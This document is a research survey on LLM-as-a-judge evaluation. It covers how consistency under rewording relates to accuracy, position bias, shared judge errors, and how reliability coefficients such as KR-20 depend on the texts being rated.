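Oesterheld compared consistency with accuracy in LLM judges that rate critiques of philosophical arguments. He measured each judge's error by how often it ranked two critiques in the wrong order, giving some pairs more weight. He measured its inconsistency by how far its average ratings of 398 critiques differed from its ratings of reworded versions, after correcting for random variation between repeated ratings and for the overall spread of its ratings. Because he reworded the critiques rather than the question, his results apply to reworded questions only by analogy.

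In the first experiment, 32 models used the same prompt. In the other two, one model used many randomly assembled prompts with different instructions, worked examples and temperatures. A positive correlation means the less consistent judges made more errors.

| What varied | Judges | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| The model, with one outlier kept | | 0.19 | 0.35 |
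| The set-up of GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| The set-up of Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The outlier is a Qwen3 model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next most inconsistent judge. Including it halves the ordinary correlation, which is then no longer statistically significant. The rank correlation hardly changes because it depends only on the model being last, not on how far behind it is.

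Correlations this weak help little in choosing between two judges. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the more consistent of two judges is also the more accurate with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. This probability is 62% for the 32 models, 58% for GPT-5 Nano and 51% for Haiku 3. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, was among the most consistent.

A weak correlation is more useful when there are many set-ups to choose from. With a correlation of 0.24, the most consistent of 116 set-ups should on average have an error about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, which would be lower than the error of roughly 73% of them. A researcher with enough labelled examples to identify the most accurate set-up directly could expect its error to be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

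The real correlations may be stronger than the measured ones. The estimates for the GPT-5 Nano set-ups were so uncertain that nearly all their confidence intervals overlapped, and noise in two measures weakens the observed correlation between them. If half the variance in each measure were noise, an observed correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.48. Oesterheld leaves open whether more samples and more critiques would make consistency a better guide to accuracy. The contrast between GPT-5 Nano and Haiku 3 may also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for their correlations overlap (roughly 0.06 to 0.40 and −0.17 to 0.22). Oesterheld cannot collect more data on Haiku 3 because Anthropic has retired it.

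A commenter on the article raised a more serious worry, that general capability drives both consistency and accuracy. If capability correlated at 0.6 with each, they would correlate with each other at 0.36 even if they had no other connection. That is nearly all of the 0.38 correlation across the 32 models. Measuring a judge's consistency would then add nothing to what we could learn about its accuracy from its score on a general benchmark.

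The GPT-5 Nano experiment largely avoids this problem because the model stays the same, so it is better evidence for someone choosing a prompt. Temperature probably doesn't explain the result either. Higher temperatures went with slightly more error and slightly less inconsistency, which would weaken the correlation if anything, and neither trend was significant. But good instructions may improve consistency and accuracy separately, so the correlation does not show that training a judge to be consistent would make it more accurate.

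### Disagreement about a single text

A researcher who has already chosen a judge can decide which verdicts to check partly by seeing which ones change with the wording. When a judge gives opposite verdicts on two equivalent wordings of a yes-or-no question, exactly one is correct, so its accuracy on those texts averages 50%. If the judge is right more than half the time on the other texts, it is less accurate on the texts where its verdict changes.

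Checking only the texts where the judge's verdict changes with the wording can miss most of its errors. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 100 of 1,000 texts and is 85% accurate on the other 900. Under either wording, it makes about 50 errors on the 100 texts and 135 on the 900. A person who reviewed only the 100 would find about 27% of the errors.

Disagreement does seem to be a sign that a text is difficult. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, human raters disagreed more often about answers on which two LLM judges also disagreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that for most models, small changes to the prompt altered labels significantly more often on texts that human coders disagreed about. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) suggests that reordering the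 options, moving the prompt or reversing the question changes a model's answers more easily when the categories are rarer or more conceptually demanding.

A judge can disagree with a human coder on a difficult text without being wrong. In the seven studies in *Observational Equivalence* with more reliable human coding, average agreement between 13 models and a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones, but another competent coder might have agreed with the models on some of the ambiguous texts. Such texts are common. In the three benchmarks that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines, human raters reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the texts for every criterion.

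Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to predict errors on single texts without human labels. For two of their benchmarks, LLMBar and LLMEval², five open models chose the better of two answers under six conditions, which gives 30 judgements per pair. The conditions combine each of two answer orders with each of three instructions. The standard instruction asks for the better answer, the strict one says any material error should make an answer lose, and the third tells the judge to check the facts first. The instructions differ more than paraphrases would, since the strict one can legitimately change the winner.

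From the judges' probabilities, Ba and colleagues calculate a risk score with three parts:

- how evenly the panel is divided
- how uncertain each judge is and how far its confidence departs from what the other judges' answers predict
- how sensitive the judges' preferences are to the changes of order and instruction

They then check whether the panel's majority verdict was wrong more often on pairs with high scores. The last two columns below give the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A useless score would get 0.50. The simple measure uses only the panel's average probability under the original condition. The Chatbot Arena results cover 17 judges and only the change of order.

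| Benchmark | Errors, all pairs | Errors, half with the lowest risk | Risk score | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The score is useful for deciding what to review first, but nearly a quarter of the judge's verdicts in the "safe" half of LLMBar were still wrong. The figures for LLMEval² are very imprecise because each of the five test sets contained only 40 pairs and about eight errors.

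Ba and colleagues give no result for sensitivity alone. The full score beat the simple measure by an average of 0.044 on the three benchmarks with varied conditions, compared with 0.006 on two others without them. The larger gain could mean that sensitivity adds information, but it could also arise because the full score draws on two to six times as many judgements as the simple measure when conditions are varied.

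To calculate the sensitivity part, Ba and colleagues estimate the average effect of each condition over all texts, then work out how far that effect would move the judges' probabilities for a particular text. This does not measure how much the verdicts on that text actually changed. They add the effects on the scale of log-odds, where the same step takes a probability from 50% to 62% but from 95% only to 97%, so sensitivity is highest where the judges are close to undecided. If a new instruction changes the verdicts on one text for reasons peculiar to that text, most of the change ends up in the model's leftover error. A more direct test would count the actual changes on each text and compare them with the judges' errors.

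Even so, the risk score can detect some errors that a vote count misses. Among cases where all the judges agreed, Ba and colleagues found that a wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a correct one with an average probability of 0.69. In one Chatbot Arena case, all 17 judges preferred an answer that the human rater had rejected, and the sensitivity part of the score was at the top of its range.

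Such shared errors are common. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the gold label on 38 texts in one task, 8 in another and 4 in a third. In the first task, the judges were wrong 34% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, all 32 would be wrong about the same text roughly once in a quadrillion. Some texts may be unusually hard or have doubtful labels, so the models don't necessarily share a flaw. In *CulturalRiddles*, the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. They often rejected valid answers that differed from the expected one, and were lenient towards wrong answers from the strongest models.

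### Stable ratings of the wrong thing

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on three benchmarks and measured the stability of 16 of them by sending identical prompts three to five times. They measured position bias by showing every pair of answers in both orders. A judge without this bias chooses the first position half the time, and the bias is the distance from that half. These are three of the judges:

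| Judge | Agreement between repeats (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Kappa with correct answers (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. It also had the third-lowest kappa of all 21 judges on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of this pattern. Only these two judges combined very high repeatability with a large position bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was both repeatable and accurate, although Norman and colleagues describe the most reproducible judges as among the least valid.

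All the judges ran at temperature zero, so high agreement between repeats is unsurprising. Paraphrasing the question might not have exposed the bias either, because a judge that favours the first answer regardless of the instruction will give the same verdict under every wording as long as the answers stay in the same order.

How accurate a judge appears also depends on the outside standard used. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. Human preferences are also unstable. Feng and colleagues found high inconsistency between human judgments of the same answers shown in opposite orders, but different people saw each order, so the result includes ordinary disagreement between raters.

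*Safety-Flag* (2026) has a more direct test of wording, in which language models decide whether to flag a text under a content policy. On a benchmark called Ethics, Qwen2.5-7B missed 47% of the texts it should have flagged under the original instruction and 51% under a paraphrase, with 12% false alarms both times. Its overall performance was stable and poor. (Similar error rates do not prove that it missed the same texts.)

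On the same benchmark, paraphrasing the instruction barely affected Gemma-2-9B, so paraphrasing alone would not have revealed a serious fault. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut the model's false alarms from 26% to 4% and raised its misses from 6% to 46%.

A judge can also answer several different questions consistently without measuring the intended property. Simons and colleagues used sets of statements to rate the certainty, importance and moral conviction of tweet authors' attitudes. The statements they kept had alpha and omega values of at least 0.82. They compared the scores with human labels of whether each tweet supported its target, opposed it or took no position. People who take a public position probably hold stronger attitudes, so all three scores should be higher for supporting and opposing tweets than for neutral ones.

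This worked for the supporting tweets. A one-point increase in the importance score multiplied the odds that a tweet was supportive instead of neutral by 3.4. For opposing tweets, the same increase multiplied the odds by 0.91, and the other two scores also pointed slightly the wrong way. (The paper's text says that only the effect of importance was significant, but its table shows only moral conviction as significant.)

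Simons and colleagues suggest that the scores may measure something like the strength of a positive evaluation, or that opposition may be a poor sign of a strong attitude. The second explanation is less convincing because answers to their single prompt about strong feelings weakly predicted opposing tweets in the expected direction. Whatever the cause, the high alpha didn't reveal the problem because the statements all failed in the same direction.

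*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) checks an LLM judge's scores against survey answers. Companies, public authorities, campaign groups and others had sent written submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation, and 348 of them had also rated their concerns in a questionnaire. A Qwen model scored each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainable AI. Over five runs, the intraclass correlation was above 0.99 for all three scores, but their correlations with the same organisations' survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

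The prompt had the model judge whether a text talked about safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the respondent was about them. An organisation can discuss a risk at length because the consultation is about it, even if it is only moderately concerned. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina rewrote the prompt to have the model predict the survey answers, and included a description of the scale and some examples, but the correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16.

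The model may still have read the submissions correctly. Business associations expressed more concern in public than in the survey, while public authorities expressed less, so part of the gap probably reflects what organisations choose to say in public. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth, and human readers of the same submissions might not have predicted its results any better. But the scores clearly cannot replace survey answers, and repeating the prompt could not have revealed this.

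### Judges that barely respond to the question

A judge that mostly ignores the question will look stable however the question is reworded. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by reversing the question. It used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote specific criteria for a good reply. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a reply met a criterion, then whether the same reply met a version of the criterion that a second model had rewritten to mean the opposite.

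If one version is the exact opposite of the other, the verdict should always change. A single judge's verdict changed for 16.8% of 1,000 replies written by Gemma and 32.2% of about 1,000 written by LLaMA. For 82% of the Gemma replies and 65% of the LLaMA replies, the judge said the reply violated both versions.

Some of those verdicts may be correct. For example, a reply that never mentions doctors violates both the original criterion "advises the patient to see a doctor" and the reversed one, "advises the patient not to see a doctor". Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the reversed criteria had the opposite meaning, but a reply can still make neither recommendation.

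A researcher who mistook the reversed criteria for paraphrases would have found 83% agreement in the Gemma results. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.01 for the same verdicts. For the LLaMA replies, agreement is 68% and kappa is also about 0.01.

In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and varied the reply. For each of 493 conversations, a model wrote one reply to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The judge gave both replies the right verdict in 37.7% of the pairs, reversed the verdicts in 17.8%, and gave the two replies the same verdict in the rest. About 60% of its verdicts were right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Mistakes in writing the replies may account for some of the failures, but this judge was clearly weak at the task.

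Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone. Its accuracy, averaged equally over the two verdicts, was 80% to 88%. This is weaker evidence that the judge neglects the replies, because some criteria are much harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable.

These results come from one small model and may not apply to stronger judges. Researchers can easily repeat the experiment with another model by including a few reversed questions and a few pairs of replies that clearly differ in the property. If the judge's ratings barely change when the question is reversed and barely differ between the paired replies, it is not measuring the property, even if its ratings are consistent.

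### A test with known answers

Zhu shows that a reliability coefficient may depend more on the texts than on the judge. He constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. For each answer, he chose at random which facts to include and often replaced a missing fact with a similar but different sentence, so he knew the correct verdict for every fact without relying on human raters.

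Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each fact as present or absent. Its output was readable for 180 answers, and 85 of the 1,800 verdicts (4.72%) were wrong. Nearly all the errors were missing facts marked as present. The judge made this mistake on 10.4% of the missing facts, but marked only 0.1% of the present facts as absent. For example, it marked a statement about an expansion valve as present in an answer about refrigerators that never mentions a valve.

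Zhu calculated KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no questions, treating the ten facts as the questions. The result was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore also score 0.52, so the figure should not be read as the judge's reliability.

The value is low even without errors because the facts are nearly unrelated. An answer that mentions the compressor is only slightly more likely to mention the condenser. The average correlation between two facts is 0.098, and for ten facts the Spearman-Brown formula then gives a value of 0.52.

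The two values match closely partly by coincidence. If the judge had made the same number of errors independently of one another, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. But its errors clustered in certain answers, which made the verdicts within an answer more alike and raised the coefficient again. The difference between the two values is also quite uncertain because only 13 questions were left in the data, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.073 to 0.074.

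### How the choice of texts changes reliability

In a simulation, Zhu varied how much the answers differed in quality. Each answer had a probability of containing any given fact, drawn evenly from a range centred on 50%. With a spread of zero, every answer had a 50% probability. With a spread of 0.8, the probabilities ran from 10% to 90%, so some answers contained nearly all the facts and others almost none. The simulated judge reversed a fixed share of the verdicts at random. The table shows the average KR-20.

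| Spread of the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

At the real judge's error rate, the choice of answers alone moves KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Psychologists call this range restriction. If all the pupils in a class have nearly the same ability, an exam cannot rank them reliably, however carefully the teacher marks it.

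A short calculation explains the pattern. An even distribution of width s has a variance of s²/12, and a yes-or-no verdict with an average of 50% has a variance of 1/4. Without errors, the correlation between two facts is the ratio of these, s²/3. If the judge reverses each verdict with probability e, the correlation shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e)²:

average correlation = (s × (1 − 2e))² / 3

KR-20 therefore depends only on the product of s and (1 − 2e). A spread of 0.6 with a 10% error rate and a spread of 0.8 with a 20% error rate both give a product of 0.48 and a KR-20 of about 0.45, so a reader cannot tell from KR-20 alone which judge made more mistakes.

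This is why Zhu objects to Choi and colleagues' cut-off of 0.7 for marginal reliability. In the earlier example, the texts' estimated quality had a variance of 0.80 and the average squared uncertainty was 0.20, so the judge passed with a reliability of 0.80. On a more uniform set of texts with a variance of 0.30, the same uncertainty gives a reliability of 0.60, so the judge fails.

The measure is still useful despite this criticism. Comparing judges that rate the same texts is fairer than holding each to a fixed cut-off, because the texts vary by the same amount for every judge. A low value is also a warning to anyone who wants to rank those particular texts, because the ratings do not separate them well, but it does not show that the judge would fail on more varied texts.

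Zhu's argument is less damaging to tests that reword the question. In his experiment, each of the table's ten columns records a different fact, so even perfect verdicts have a low alpha. Equivalent paraphrases should all receive the same answer, so a perfect judge would produce identical columns and an alpha of 1. A lower alpha means that the judge is inconsistent or that the paraphrases are not equivalent. Questions about different aspects of a property, such as the three about sycophancy, fall between these cases. A perfect judge would answer them differently for some texts, and nobody knows in advance what its alpha would be.

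When the columns are paraphrases, range restriction still affects alpha and dependability, but not the variance component for wording. A wording that raises every rating by 0.4 points does so whether the texts are varied or nearly alike. Zhu therefore accepts varying the wording as a way to learn something about the judge itself.

If Claude Haiku accepted the same missing facts as present under every paraphrase, rewording the question would not reveal those errors. A researcher would need gold labels to find them, at least for a sample of the texts. The labels would also help the researcher decide which checklist facts to rewrite first. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 facts accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.
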